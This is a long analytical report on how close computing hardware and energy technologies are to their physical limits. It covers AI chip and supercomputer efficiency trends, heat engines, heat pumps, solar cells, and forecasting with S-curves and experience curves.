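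The 500th machine has done much worse, partly because owners replace supercomputers less often. Benhari and colleagues count about 100 new systems a year since 2020, fewer than in the past. The last machine on the June 2026 list had been 476th six months earlier, so new systems had pushed it down only 24 places. With fewer new systems, the machines at the bottom of the list are older, and their performance lags behind what the newest chips can do.

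The last two rows support Vinding better. The most efficient machine of 2023 achieved 65.4 billion FLOP/J, and by June 2026 the best figure was only 12 percent higher. On HPCG, a test that depends mostly on how fast a machine can move data, Japan's Fugaku led in 2021 and was still third in 2026 with the same score. LineShine, the Chinese machine that now leads both rankings, achieves only 1 percent of its headline speed on this test. Performance has improved little in five years for work that needs 64-bit numbers and a lot of memory traffic.

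AI does not need 64-bit numbers and, with careful programming, does not need as much data traffic. Another of the organisers' tests lets machines do most of the work with shorter numbers and then correct the answer to 64-bit accuracy. El Capitan, the second-fastest machine on the main list, runs 9.6 times as fast on this test as on the standard one. A Japanese system built from NVIDIA's B200 chips, the generation between the H100 and Rubin, runs 24.4 times as fast. Chip designers have evidently focused on speeding up work with shorter numbers, and the main ranking does not count those gains.

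The ranking also misses many of the largest machines, because submission is voluntary and AI companies have little reason to take part. TOP500 (2026) announced in November that just 27 systems were new, the fewest ever. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the list's combined performance had grown by only 4.4 percent in six months. The organisers say in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) that AI companies are buying up the chips and memory, and that technical progress has not slowed. They have an interest in that explanation, but it is consistent with sales figures from the research group Epoch AI, which found that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year.

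### AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and fits trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The 16-bit performance of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6-fold a year. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year and electrical power 2.0-fold.

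Dividing 2.5 by 2.0 gives an efficiency gain of 1.25 times a year. Pilz and colleagues estimated efficiency directly and got 1.34, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. The two figures are compatible because the power trend is uncertain and could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.2. Most of the gain came from new chips. Better cooling and power supply in the buildings contributed less than 5 percent a year.

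Comparing the first and last leaders gives a lower rate. Summit, the fastest AI supercomputer at the start of 2019, needed 13 megawatts. xAI's Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had more than 50 times Summit's performance and needed about 300 megawatts, or 23 times the power. Efficiency therefore slightly more than doubled in six years, whereas improvement of 1.34 times a year would have raised it about sixfold. Two machines are a poor basis for a trend, and the power figure for Colossus is an estimate of its peak demand, but 1.34 may be somewhat high for the very largest systems.

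By either measure, most of the growth came from building more hardware. If performance grows 2.5-fold and power doubles, extra electricity accounts for about three-quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Pilz and colleagues calculate that on these trends the leading system of June 2030 would use two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They expect power to be the main constraint. Growth has continued since they wrote. ITPro puts the combined capacity of the two biggest AI sites of November 2026 at 2.1 million H100s, with each site having about five times the capacity of Colossus.

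### Where the gains in AI chips came from

Comparing NVIDIA's H100 (2022) with its Rubin chip (2026) shows how much of the improvement per chip could be repeated. The H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, and Rubin performs 35 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second. The factor of 35 breaks down roughly as follows.

| Source | Factor | Can it be repeated? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 16 bits to 4 | 8.8 | Two more halvings at most |
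| More silicon, from one large die to two | 2 | Yes, at a roughly proportional cost |
| Smaller transistors, from a 5-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one | about 1.35 | Yes, but slowly |
| Everything else, such as layout and clock speed | about 1.5 | Unclear |

The first factor is Rubin's speed at four bits divided by its speed at 16. The third assumes that Rubin gained as much density as the densest 3-nanometre chips did, and the fourth is whatever remains, so both are rough. Power has no row of its own because the extra silicon uses it. Power rose from 700 to 1,800 watts, a factor of 2.6, while 16-bit speed quadrupled, so efficiency at 16 bits improved by a factor of about 1.6 in four years.

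Shortening the numbers has been by far the largest source of gains, and it will run out first. Only two halvings remain after four bits, to two bits and then to one. In theory, each halving saves up to a factor of four in a multiplier, so these two could add at most a factor of 16, and only if neural networks still worked with such crude numbers. In practice, Rubin gained only a factor of two by going from eight bits to four.

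Companies can keep adding silicon and power for longer, by putting a third and fourth die in each package and more packages in each data centre, until money or electricity runs short. But if transistors are no longer getting cheaper, twice the silicon costs about twice as much, and using more power does not improve efficiency. Adding silicon and power expands supply, which the argument from limits does not rule out.

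Smaller transistors, which are what people usually mean by Moore's law, contributed the least of the four. This helps explain how Moore's law could falter during the fastest expansion of computing in history. It is also a reason not to treat the 35-fold gain as a trend.

### How long the headroom would last

The 207-fold headroom that Ho and colleagues estimated for the H100 amounts to 7.7 doublings. At their rate of one every 2.7 years, it would last about 21 years, until the mid-2040s. Other measured rates give different answers:

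| Trend in efficiency | Doubling time | Years to gain a factor of 207 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 to Rubin at 8 bits, 2022–2026 | 2.2 years | 17 |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.4 years | 18 |
| Most efficient Top500 machine, 2013–2023 | 2.6 years | 20 |
| Rate cited by Ho and colleagues | 2.7 years | 21 |
| Most efficient Top500 machine, 2021–2026 | 3.8 years | 30 |
| H100 to Rubin at 16 bits, 2022–2026 | about 6 years | 46 |

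The H100 is about twice as fast at eight bits as at 16, while Rubin is more than four times as fast at eight bits, so progress from the H100 to Rubin looks fast at eight bits and slow at 16. NVIDIA presumably favoured the formats its customers use most. The slow 16-bit rate may therefore reflect commercial priorities more than difficulty improving the transistors, but the fast 8-bit rate depends partly on shifting effort towards those formats, which cannot go on for long.

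The limit of 207 applies to a fixed number of bits, so switching to shorter numbers uses up none of it. This is why the 35-fold gain in operations per second used up so little of the limit.

### What the roadmaps plan

The chip industry's shared plan is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, published by the engineering association IEEE. The 2022 edition projected that gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, would fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank that much in both directions, 1.6 times as many would fit in the same area, compared with about 180 times as many if the number doubled every two years for 15 years. According to Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, the same edition forecast that this kind of shrinking would "slow down and saturate around 2028".

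Some of the dates have since slipped. The roadmap once scheduled a half-pitch of 8 nanometres, meaning wires 16 nanometres apart from centre to centre, for 2028. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* reports that the roadmap now schedules it for 2033, with 7 nanometres following in 2034. The roadmap attributes the delay to chipmakers finding other ways to fit more into the same area, such as moving the wires that supply power to the back of the chip, which shrinks each circuit without making any feature finer. The blogger leaves open whether scaling has hit a plateau or engineers keep finding easier options. Both may be true, since chipmakers have little reason to look for alternatives while making features finer is still cheap.

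Beyond the end of the decade, chipmakers plan to build upwards. Kressel reports that industry sources expect three-dimensional structures to double transistor density over the next ten years, a fifth of the old pace. Asterisk collected more optimistic projections in 2023. Stacking the two kinds of transistor used in CMOS could double density, and Intel had announced work on new materials, with a promised tenfold improvement by 2030. Three years later, a gain of under 20 percent in SRAM density makes that look very unlikely. Memory makers have more experience with stacking, and Samsung expected to reach 1,000 layers by 2030.

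Stacking transistors also saves less energy than shrinking them did. It shortens some of the wires, but a transistor in an upper layer uses as much energy per switch as one in the bottom layer, and its heat is harder to remove. In Ho and colleagues' model, the planned reduction in gate pitch would cut wire energy by only about a fifth. The published plans therefore cover only a small part of the 207-fold headroom, and the rest depends on inventions that are not yet on any roadmap.

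### Past forecasts of the end

People have predicted the end of Moore's law for decades. In June 2021, Vinding expected it to end "within the next few years". On transistors alone, he was about half right. SRAM scaling stalled, the 3-nanometre generation was disappointing, and transistor density is below its long-run trend. But density has been about as far below trend before, just ahead of major new generations.

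Vinding wrongly expected computing progress to slow along with Moore's law. He dismissed the rapid growth in the computation used to train the largest AI models, saying it did not appear to have continued after 2018, but Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that it grew 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Vinding had thought such growth unsustainable because AI companies were losing so much money. He was right about the losses, but investors turned out to be willing to spend far more.

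The blogger took the other side in a 2021 essay. According to Epoch AI's summary, he thought a further 20- to 100-fold increase in transistor density was probably achievable, depending on how well stacking works. He was right that far more money would flow into AI hardware, but too pessimistic about DRAM, which he thought had stopped scaling. He now writes that he should have noticed how critical the SRAM problem would be. He had also listed many new kinds of memory that might replace DRAM, reasoning that one of them would probably succeed. Little has been heard of most of them since, and he concludes that novel nanotechnologies have a "really, really bad base rate". The same caution applies to assuming that, because there are many alternatives to CMOS, one of them must work.

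A reader of the essay gave a 65 percent chance that standard AI chips would perform ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10 percent chance of a hundred times as many. The blogger was more pessimistic. Four years later, he asked the AI model Claude, which estimated that efficiency had risen 2.9 times so far and would reach about eight times the original level by 2028 if the trend holds. He does not treat this as a careful measurement, and the shift to numbers with fewer bits makes the bet hard to settle. Still, 2.9 times in four years is a doubling every 2.6 years, close to the rate Ho and colleagues cite.

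Epoch AI's 2022 forecast is the most precise. It used data on 1,948 graphics chips from 2006 to 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of processor cores explained almost all of their progress. The model extends both trends until transistors reach their minimum size, most likely between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, and cores reach their minimum number of transistors. The median dates for the two limits are 2030 and 2033. The model predicts that performance will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 32-bit operations per second.

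That period has not started yet, so the forecast cannot have failed. NVIDIA rates the H100's general-purpose cores at 0.67 × 10^14 such operations per second, just below the predicted range. But the model excludes tensor cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and does not allow for stacked designs. Rubin already performs 4 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, mostly by methods the model leaves out, so graphics chips could level off as predicted while AI chips kept improving.

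The model also uses the generation's name as the size of the transistor. Epoch AI checked that the two had moved together in the past, but it had little data on recent designs, and chips sold as "3 nanometre" have gates about 48 nanometres apart. A generation that companies call "0.7 nanometre" would still be made of parts many atoms wide, so reaching that label by 2030 would not mean that transistors had reached the atomic limit behind the model's plateau.

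## How close other technologies are to their physical limits

Ordinary CMOS chips may still be able to become a hundred times more energy-efficient, while the best electric motors can improve by a few percent. Most other technologies lie in between. The Carnot limit on heat engines and the Shockley-Queisser limit on solar cells matter most for electricity supply.

### Heat engines and the Carnot limit

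Murphy's ceiling on heat engine efficiency, known as the Carnot limit, follows from entropy, the quantity behind the Landauer limit. Suppose an engine takes heat Q_h from a source at absolute temperature T_h. The source loses entropy of Q_h/T_h. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings, at temperature T_c, must gain at least as much, which requires waste heat Q_c of at least Q_h × T_c/T_h. The work is whatever remains:

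W = Q_h − Q_c ≤ Q_h × (1 − T_c/T_h)

Gas enters the turbine of a modern power station at around 1,900 kelvin. With surroundings at 300 kelvin, the limit on efficiency is 84 percent. The best gas power plants, which use the exhaust of a gas turbine to raise steam for a second turbine, reach about 64 percent, leaving headroom of a factor of 1.3. Cullen (2009), in *Engineering Fundamentals of Energy Efficiency*, gives 40 percent as the world average for gas-fired plants. Bringing an average plant up to the best existing standard would therefore improve its efficiency by a factor of 1.6, more than further invention could add afterwards.

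A hotter flame would raise the maximum efficiency only a little, to 90 percent at 3,000 kelvin, and turbine blades could not withstand the heat. But the Carnot limit applies only to machines that first turn fuel into heat. A fuel cell turns chemical energy directly into electricity and could in principle convert nearly all of it.

Smaller engines are further from their limits. *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency* (Paoli and Cullen, 2019) estimates the "technical limit" of several devices, meaning the highest steady efficiency they could reach at any cost, given unavoidable friction and other losses. For car and truck engines, the estimated limit is 56 to 62 percent and the best available efficiency is 36.5 percent, so headroom is about 1.6. For jet engines, the estimated limit is 54 to 58 percent and the best available efficiency is 41 percent.

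### Heat pumps

A heat pump is a heat engine in reverse. It uses work to move heat from a cold place to a warmer one, and the same entropy argument gives the most heat it can deliver per unit of work:

Q_h/W ≤ T_h/(T_h − T_c)

If a house is at 20°C and the air outside is at 10°C, T_h is 293 kelvin and the difference is 10, so one unit of electricity could deliver up to 29 units of heat. One of those units comes from the electricity and the other 28 from the outside air. Heat pumps in use deliver about four units, so they could improve by at most a factor of about seven.

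Much of that gap comes from the need to move heat quickly. The fluid inside the pump has to be well above room temperature, perhaps 45°C, to warm the room fast enough, and colder than the outside air, perhaps 3°C, to draw heat from it. The limit between those temperatures is 318/42, or 7.6, and the pump achieves about half of that. Larger radiators, which take more metal and wall space but no new science, would let the fluid run closer to room temperature.

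A heat pump's limit also depends on the outdoor temperature. Cullen compares a typical heat pump, which delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity, with an ideal one that delivers ten. The limit is ten when it is about 29 degrees colder outside than inside, such as −9°C outdoors and 20°C indoors. On such days, when people need heating most, heat pumps could improve only by a factor of about three.

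Air conditioners are the same kind of machine, and Paoli and Cullen find little room to improve them. The best model on the market removes 8.5 units of heat per unit of electricity over a European season, and they put the technical limit at 9 to 11. That limit assumes that the machine keeps its present cycle and that its heat exchanger needs a temperature difference of a few degrees, so it is closer to a paradigm limit. It leaves headroom of a factor of 1.1 to 1.3, although the machine is several times below its physical limit.

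An electric heater shows how a high efficiency percentage can mislead. On the mild day above, it delivers one unit of heat from electricity that could deliver 29 at the physical limit. It still counts as 100 percent efficient by the usual definition, because it turns all its electricity into heat.

### The Shockley-Queisser limit

Sunlight consists of photons with different amounts of energy. A solar cell is made of a semiconductor, in which an electron can carry current only after gaining a minimum energy, called the band gap. Photons with less energy than the band gap pass through without effect, while each photon with more energy frees one electron and the excess turns into heat. A semiconductor with a narrow band gap therefore absorbs many photons but gets little usable energy from each, and one with a wide band gap absorbs fewer but gets more from each.

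The best compromise is a band gap of about 1.34 electronvolts. Full sun delivers 100 milliwatts per square centimetre, and from this such a cell can produce at most about 35 milliamperes per square centimetre. If every electron came out at 1.34 volts, the cell would produce 47 milliwatts per square centimetre, or 47 percent of the sunlight's power.

The cell can't deliver that much, because anything that absorbs light also emits it. Some freed electrons fall back and emit photons, and more of them do so as the voltage rises. At about 1.08 volts the cell emits as much as it absorbs and no current is left. The cell has to run somewhat below that voltage to produce any power, which reduces the output by another 11 percent. Multiplying 35 milliamperes by 1.08 volts and by 0.89 gives about 33.7 milliwatts, so the limit is 33.7 percent.

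William Shockley and Hans Queisser published this argument in 1961. Silicon's band gap is slightly too narrow, and silicon also loses electrons without emitting light, so its own efficiency limit is 29.4 percent, according to GreenStyle's *Celle solari tandem perovskite silicio* (2026). Commercial silicon panels are just above 24 percent efficient, and the record for a silicon cell is 28.1 percent, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026). The tester masked the edges of that cell, and a similar cell reached 27.8 percent without a mask. Either way, the best silicon cells can become only about 5 percent more efficient than they are now.

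The Shockley-Queisser limit assumes a single semiconductor. A tandem cell stacks two. The upper layer absorbs the high-energy photons and the lower one absorbs the rest, so less energy turns into heat. For silicon beneath perovskite, a family of cheap crystalline materials, the efficiency limit is around 43 percent. pv Europe's *LONGi breaks 35.5 percent barrier for perovskite tandem cells* (2026) reports the current record, set by the Chinese manufacturer LONGi. Another Chinese company, JinkoSolar, has reached 35.24 percent, according to pv magazine's *JinkoSolar claims 35.24% efficiency for perovskite-silicon tandem solar cell* (2026).

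These records come from small samples. The efficiency of LONGi's tandem cells falls from 35.2 percent at one square centimetre to 34.3 percent at 261 square centimetres, and to 29.4 percent in a module of 1.7 square metres. Most of what buyers could gain in the next few years would therefore come from making large panels as good as existing small cells.

Adding more layers to a solar cell raises its maximum efficiency further. With infinitely many layers and the most concentrated sunlight possible, the limit would be about 87 percent. The Carnot limit for a heat engine with the sun as its hot side, at 5,800 kelvin, is 95 percent.

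### Which solar cells exceed 40 percent

Vinding's figure of above 40 percent for the best solar panels applies to laboratory cells under concentrated light. In 2014, Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, reached 46 percent with a four-layer cell under light 508 times as strong as ordinary sunlight. The institute later raised this to 47.6 percent at 665 times ordinary sunlight with a better antireflection coating.

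Concentrating sunlight helps because a cell's voltage rises with the brightness of the light. At 665 times normal sunlight, each layer gains about 0.17 volts. But the lenses can only focus light that comes straight from the sun, so the equipment has to follow the sun and does poorly under cloud. pv magazine's *Fraunhofer ISE sets new world record with 36.7% efficient CPV module* (2014) describes a module built from cells of only seven square millimetres. The cells had reached 44.7 percent efficiency but the module reached 36.7 percent, a loss of nearly a fifth.

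The best module of any kind that does not concentrate sunlight is 34.4 percent efficient, according to pv magazine, but it measures only 0.08 square metres and uses expensive materials. Correcting Vinding's figure makes ordinary panels look worse than he thought, but he was right that solar panels cannot become ten times as efficient. Even the 87 percent ceiling is only 3.6 times the efficiency of a 24 percent panel.

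### The range of headroom

Limits on other technologies come from several sources. For motors, the limit is 100 percent efficiency, because energy is conserved. The best industrial motors that Paoli and Cullen found are 96.8 percent efficient, and better magnetic materials could bring them to about 98 percent.

The limit for lamps depends on the human eye. Lumens measure light by how bright it looks, and green looks brightest, so a perfect green lamp would give 683 lumens per watt. White light also needs red and blue, which lowers Paoli and Cullen's technical limit for LEDs to between 284 and 350, which they compared with a 2015 benchmark of 107. Lamps in the top class of the European Union's energy label must now give at least 210, so they have closed about half of the gap between the benchmark and the limit on a logarithmic scale.

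Chemistry sets the minimum energy needed to make ammonia and aluminium. Making a tonne of ammonia from air and water takes at least 20 gigajoules because the ammonia holds that much energy. The best plants, which run on natural gas, use about 28 gigajoules. Separating a kilogram of aluminium from its oxide takes at least 8 kilowatt-hours. A modern smelter uses about 13 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 0.4 kilograms of carbon, or about 17 kilowatt-hours in all, counting the energy in the carbon.

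Batteries are close to their physical limit in efficiency but far from it in energy stored per kilogram. A lithium-ion battery returns over 90 percent of the energy put into it, and a good cell stores about 300 watt-hours per kilogram. The reaction of lithium with oxygen releases about 3,500 watt-hours per kilogram of material. No working battery comes near that figure, which excludes the casing and everything else that does not react.

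Messages cannot travel faster than light in a vacuum. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so a signal from London to New York takes at least 27 milliseconds instead of 19. Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, but few radio links cross oceans.

The table lists the technologies in order of how much room for improvement they have left. The values for ammonia, aluminium and batteries compare rounded industry figures with limits from standard chemical data.

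| Technology and measure | Achieved | Limit | Headroom | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor, efficiency | 96.8% | 100% | 1.03 | Paoli and Cullen, 2019 |
| Single-junction silicon cell, efficiency | 28.1% | 33.7% (silicon: 29.4%) | 1.2 (1.05) | pv magazine, June 2026; pv Europe, July 2026; GreenStyle, 2026 |
| Silicon-perovskite tandem cell, efficiency | 35.5% | 43% | 1.2 | pv Europe, July 2026 |
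| Gas power plant, efficiency | 64% | 84% | 1.3 | Industry value, 2020s; Carnot limit at 1,900 K |
| Ammonia, energy per tonne | 28 GJ | 20 GJ | 1.4 | Industry value, 2020s; chemical data |
| LED lamp, lumens per watt | 210 | 284–350 | 1.4–1.7 | EU label, 2020s; Paoli and Cullen, 2019 |
| Signal delay, London to New York | 27 ms | 19 ms | 1.5 | Speed of light in glass and in vacuum |
| Aluminium, energy per kilogram | 17 kWh | 8 kWh | 2 | Industry value, 2020s; chemical data |
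| Heat pump, heat per unit of electricity | 4 | 29 | 7 | Forum comment, undated; Carnot limit for 10 degrees |
| Battery, energy per kilogram | 300 Wh | 3,500 Wh | 12 | Industry value, 2020s; chemical data |
| Crops, sunlight turned into food | 0.1% | 4.6% | 46 | Forum comment, undated; plant biology |
| Rock crushing, efficiency | 1% | 100% | 100 | Forum comment, undated |

The last two rows need more care than the others. An average field of cereals yields about four tonnes of grain per hectare, which stores roughly 0.1 percent of the energy in the sunlight that falls on the field in a year. Biologists calculate that a plant such as wheat could store at most 4.6 percent, and *The role of end-use energy conversion efficiency as a climate mitigation tool* (Paoli, 2019) puts the efficiency of plants at about 4 percent. But only about half of a cereal plant is grain, which cuts the headroom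 from a factor of 46 to 23. Record wheat fields yield about 17 tonnes per hectare, and the headroom above those is about a factor of five.

The rock-crushing figure compares the energy needed to create the new surfaces of the broken rock with the energy the machine uses. Most of the remaining energy becomes heat as grains rub against each other. An ideal machine would have to split every grain exactly where needed, and nobody knows how to build one, so a headroom of 100 is a poor guide to what engineers could achieve.

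### What the efficiency of a device leaves out

Even when a device has almost no room for improvement, the task people use it for may still be possible with much less energy. An electric car's motor may be 90 percent efficient, but if the car weighs two tonnes and carries one 75-kilogram person, the passenger makes up less than 4 percent of the mass it moves. Moving someone along level ground has no minimum energy requirement, because a perfect vehicle would recover through braking all the energy it used to speed up.

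With the same motor, a narrow 200-kilogram vehicle travelling at 90 kilometres an hour would use roughly a quarter of the energy per kilometre that the two-tonne car uses. At that speed, the car has to overcome about 200 newtons of rolling resistance and 225 newtons of air drag. The smaller vehicle, with a third of the car's effective frontal area, would face about 27 and 75 newtons. Filling the car with four people would save nearly as much energy per person. Neither change requires a better motor, but many buyers would refuse either one.

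At a given flow, the friction in a pipe falls roughly with the fifth power of its diameter, so a pipe 20 percent wider needs about 60 percent less pumping power. *How big is the energy efficiency resource?* (Lovins, 2018) argues that most analysts treat efficiency as a limited and dwindling resource because they overlook gains from designing whole systems, and so save less and pay more than they should. Lovins has promoted efficiency for decades, so his optimism is unsurprising, but the physics of pipes and cars supports his argument.

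Efficiency may also not have been the designers' top priority. Paoli and Cullen point out that most losses grow with how intensely a device works, so a smaller, lighter machine tends to waste more energy. They think it plausible that engine designers have historically prioritized power for a given size over lower fuel use.

### The efficiency of the whole energy chain

Energy passes through several steps between a coal mine and a warm room, and the losses compound. Cullen and Allwood (2010), in *The efficient use of energy*, traced the world's energy from fuels to final services such as transport and warmth. They separated conversion devices, such as engines and heaters, from passive systems, such as cars and houses, which hold useful energy for a while before it escapes as low-temperature heat.

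In *Theoretical efficiency limits in energy conversion devices*, Cullen and Allwood (2010) calculated how far conversion devices are from perfection. They measured efficiency using exergy, the amount of work that a quantity of energy could do. Electricity is nearly all exergy, while warm air in a room has very little, so an electric heater is wasteful by this measure.

Cullen's thesis sets out the method in full. For each device, he multiplied the ordinary efficiency by a quality factor that allows for the kind of energy going in and coming out. He then multiplied the efficiencies of successive steps:

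whole chain = fuel processing × electricity generation × final device

For electric motors, this gives 93 percent × 32 percent × 56 percent, or 17 percent. The 56 percent is far below the 97 percent of the best motors because it covers older motors and includes the pump or fan that the motor drives. Murphy's and Vinding's figure of 90 percent for motors is correct, but it covers only one step in a process that wastes five-sixths of the original energy.

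| Final device | Energy supplied, 2005 (exajoules) | Efficiency of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engine | 11 | 25% |
| Diesel engine | 58 | 20% |
| Electric motor | 55 | 17% |
| Petrol engine | 41 | 12% |
| Gas burner | 47 | 12% |
| Electric heater | 58 | 7% |
| Refrigerator or air conditioner | 33 | 2% |
| All devices | 475 | 11% |

If every conversion device were perfect, the world could have had the same heat, motion and light from 55 exajoules (1 exajoule is 10^18 joules) instead of 475, a saving of 89 percent and a headroom of 8.6. The overall efficiency of 11 percent is an estimate, because global data on individual devices are poor and Cullen took most of his efficiencies from a study of the world in 1990, then scaled them up to account for later progress.

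That calculation assumes cars and houses stay as they are. In a separate part of the thesis, Cullen estimated that passive systems could save 73 percent of the energy through changes he judged practical, such as thicker insulation and lighter vehicles. He published the figure with Allwood and a colleague in 2011. Because savings at successive steps multiply, perfect devices serving well-designed buildings and vehicles would need only about 3 percent of the energy, a headroom of about 30. No one should expect savings close to that, because the figure combines a practical estimate with one that assumes every machine is perfect.

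Cullen's later work is much more cautious. Paoli and Cullen write that conversion devices cannot reach their theoretical limits in practice. They also reject an intermediate estimate of 85 percent, based on a rule of thumb for machines that have to work at a useful speed, because it left out unavoidable losses. Using their own technical limits, they found that better devices could cut the United Kingdom's energy use by 25 percent.

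In between, Cullen's team compared 35 technologies in a study with the oil company BP, described in the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Tackling global energy savings through efficiency improvements*. The team found practical savings of 217 exajoules, about 40 percent of world energy supply and half the savings possible at the technical limit.

| Estimate | What changes | Saving | Headroom |
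|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen, world | Conversion devices become perfect | 89% | 8.6 |
| Cullen, world | Buildings, factories and vehicles improve as far as practical | 73% | 3.7 |
| University of Cambridge Department of Engineering, world | 35 technologies improve as far as practical | 40% | 1.7 |
| Paoli and Cullen, United Kingdom | Final devices reach their technical limits | 25% | 1.3 |

The first and last estimates differ so much mainly because they measure different things. Paoli and Cullen leave out power stations, where much of the loss occurs. They also use ordinary efficiency, which puts a good gas boiler near 100 percent, although they note that its exergy efficiency would be about 15 percent. A household that replaced its boiler with a heat pump could use far less energy, but this would not count as an improvement in boilers. The 25 percent therefore includes only the energy people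 could save by improving each kind of machine without switching to another.

Existing technology could deliver nearly two-thirds of that saving. If every device in the United Kingdom matched the best now on sale, energy use would fall by about 16 percent. The rest of the saving would require research. Adoption is also slow. Paoli examined three scenarios from the International Energy Agency and found that better conversion devices saved only 3.2 to 4.2 percent of all the energy used from 2014 to 2060.

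### The dispute over cherry-picking

Vinding quoted Murphy's list of 90 percent efficient technologies in a later essay, and a forum commenter called the list "seriously cherry picked". The commenter cited a book in progress by Anders Sandberg, who researches the far future, and argued that most technologies are far below their fundamental limits. The heat pump, crop and rock-crushing figures in the table above come from that comment. Vinding replied that he had meant the list as examples of technologies near a limit, not as a representative sample. He gave long-distance communication as another example, since its speed reached the speed of light many decades ago and cannot increase that much again.

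The reader's examples are no more representative than Murphy's, since all three come from the far end of the range. Eight of the 12 technologies in the table have headroom of about a factor of two or less, including several that neither Murphy nor the reader mentioned. But the 12 aren't a random sample either, so this count is weak evidence.

Weighting each technology by the energy it uses is a fairer test, but the result depends on the choice of limit. The reader is right about the physical limit, since Cullen found that about half of the world's energy goes to providing heat, at an average efficiency of 10 percent. Vinding is closer if we use the technical limit, because improving each existing kind of machine would save only a quarter of the energy used in the one country studied.

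The history of lighting also supports Vinding on one point. Paoli cites data showing that lighting became about a thousand times more efficient between 1800 and 2000. White LEDs can improve by at most a factor of 1.7, so lighting cannot repeat that gain. The reader's examples suggest that large gains remain elsewhere, but a sevenfold gain in heat pumps would be much smaller than the thousandfold gain in lighting.

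Both sides were also arguing about energy efficiency alone, which leaves out the large falls in the price of solar panels and batteries.

### Which technologies are near a limit

Technologies tend to be close to their physical limits when most of the energy they use has to end up in the product. Ammonia holds most of the energy used to make it, and a motor converts nearly all of its electricity into motion, so no design could produce either with much less energy. Solar cells and power plants are also close to their limits, since they already produce a large share of the maximum electricity that physics allows. Decades of competition to lower fuel and electricity bills have closed much of the gap between these technologies and their limits.

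Technologies are far from their limit when the task would ideally need little or no energy. An ideal system would need almost none to carry a person along a level road, or to keep a house warm if the walls barely leaked heat. In such cases nearly all the energy goes on leaks, friction, speed and the use of cheap equipment. Of the 420 exajoules that conversion devices wasted in 2005, Cullen attributes 172 to heat transfer, 128 to combustion and only 22 to friction. Much of the heat-transfer loss comes from using very hot flames for jobs that need only mild warmth.

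Closing these gaps usually means replacing the whole system, by insulating a house or halving a car's weight, and buildings and vehicles last for decades. The physical limit is too distant to be much help in predicting gains. Cullen's practical estimate of a factor of 3.7 for buildings, factories and vehicles is a better guide. It is well above the factor of two that Murphy allowed for the whole energy system, but less than one order of magnitude.

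## Whether past performance data reveal a coming plateau

Physics limits how efficient a solar cell can be, but not how cheaply it can be made. Forecasters have no limit to calculate for prices and many other measures, so they study past data for signs that improvement is levelling off, usually by looking for an S-curve.

### Why an S-curve hides its ceiling

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve, in which performance y grows at the rate

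dy/dt = k × (1 − y/L) × y,

where L is the ceiling and k the initial growth rate. The percentage growth rate at any moment is therefore k × (1 − y/L). When performance is at 0.5 percent of the ceiling, growth runs at 99.5 percent of its initial rate. At 5 percent of the ceiling it still runs at 95 percent, although headroom has shrunk from a factor of 200 to a factor of 20.

Ordinary noise hides the early slowdown in growth as a technology approaches its ceiling. If growth starts at 10 percent a year, it falls only from 9.95 to 9.5 percent during the roughly 23 years it takes performance to rise from 0.5 to 5 percent of the ceiling. Solar panel prices have fallen by about 10 percent a year, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimate their year-to-year scatter at about 15 percentage points. That scatter makes a 23-year average uncertain by about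 three points, seven times the slowdown. Growth falls to half its initial rate only when performance reaches half the ceiling, and by then performance can only double.

Even perfect data may not reveal a coming plateau. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, and only then slow down. A curve with a ceiling of 1 and another with a ceiling of 5 are identical until they reach 0.5, so no earlier measurement could tell them apart. The spread of a new product may well follow such a curve, because its first buyers are enthusiasts, whose purchases reveal little about how many other people will want it.

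People who fit S-curves tend to predict a plateau too soon. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, explains that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow. Sandberg and colleagues collected predictions of when world oil production would peak. In 1956 the geophysicist M. King Hubbert expected the peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasters expected it soon, but production kept rising. Forecasts are more reliable when physics sets the ceiling, as it does for the efficiency of silicon solar cells, because forecasters then need the data only to estimate the growth rate and timing.

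### Experience curves

An experience curve relates cost to the amount produced so far. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) gives the formula as

Y = aX^b,

where X is the cumulative number of units produced, Y the average unit cost, a the cost of the first unit and b a negative exponent. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^b. With an exponent of −0.32, 2^b is 0.80, so every doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent. Ten doublings, or about a thousand times the output, bring it down to 11 percent of where it started. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed the relationship for aircraft in 1936, and economists often call it Wright's law. The cost of Ford's Model T also followed it quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

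The formula sets no minimum price, but a price that follows it can still flatten over time. A factory with constant output needs ten years to double what it made in its first ten years, and another 20 years to double the total again. In a saturated market, improvement therefore slows even if each doubling cuts the price by the same percentage. This kind of plateau comes from limited demand, so a new use for the product could end it.

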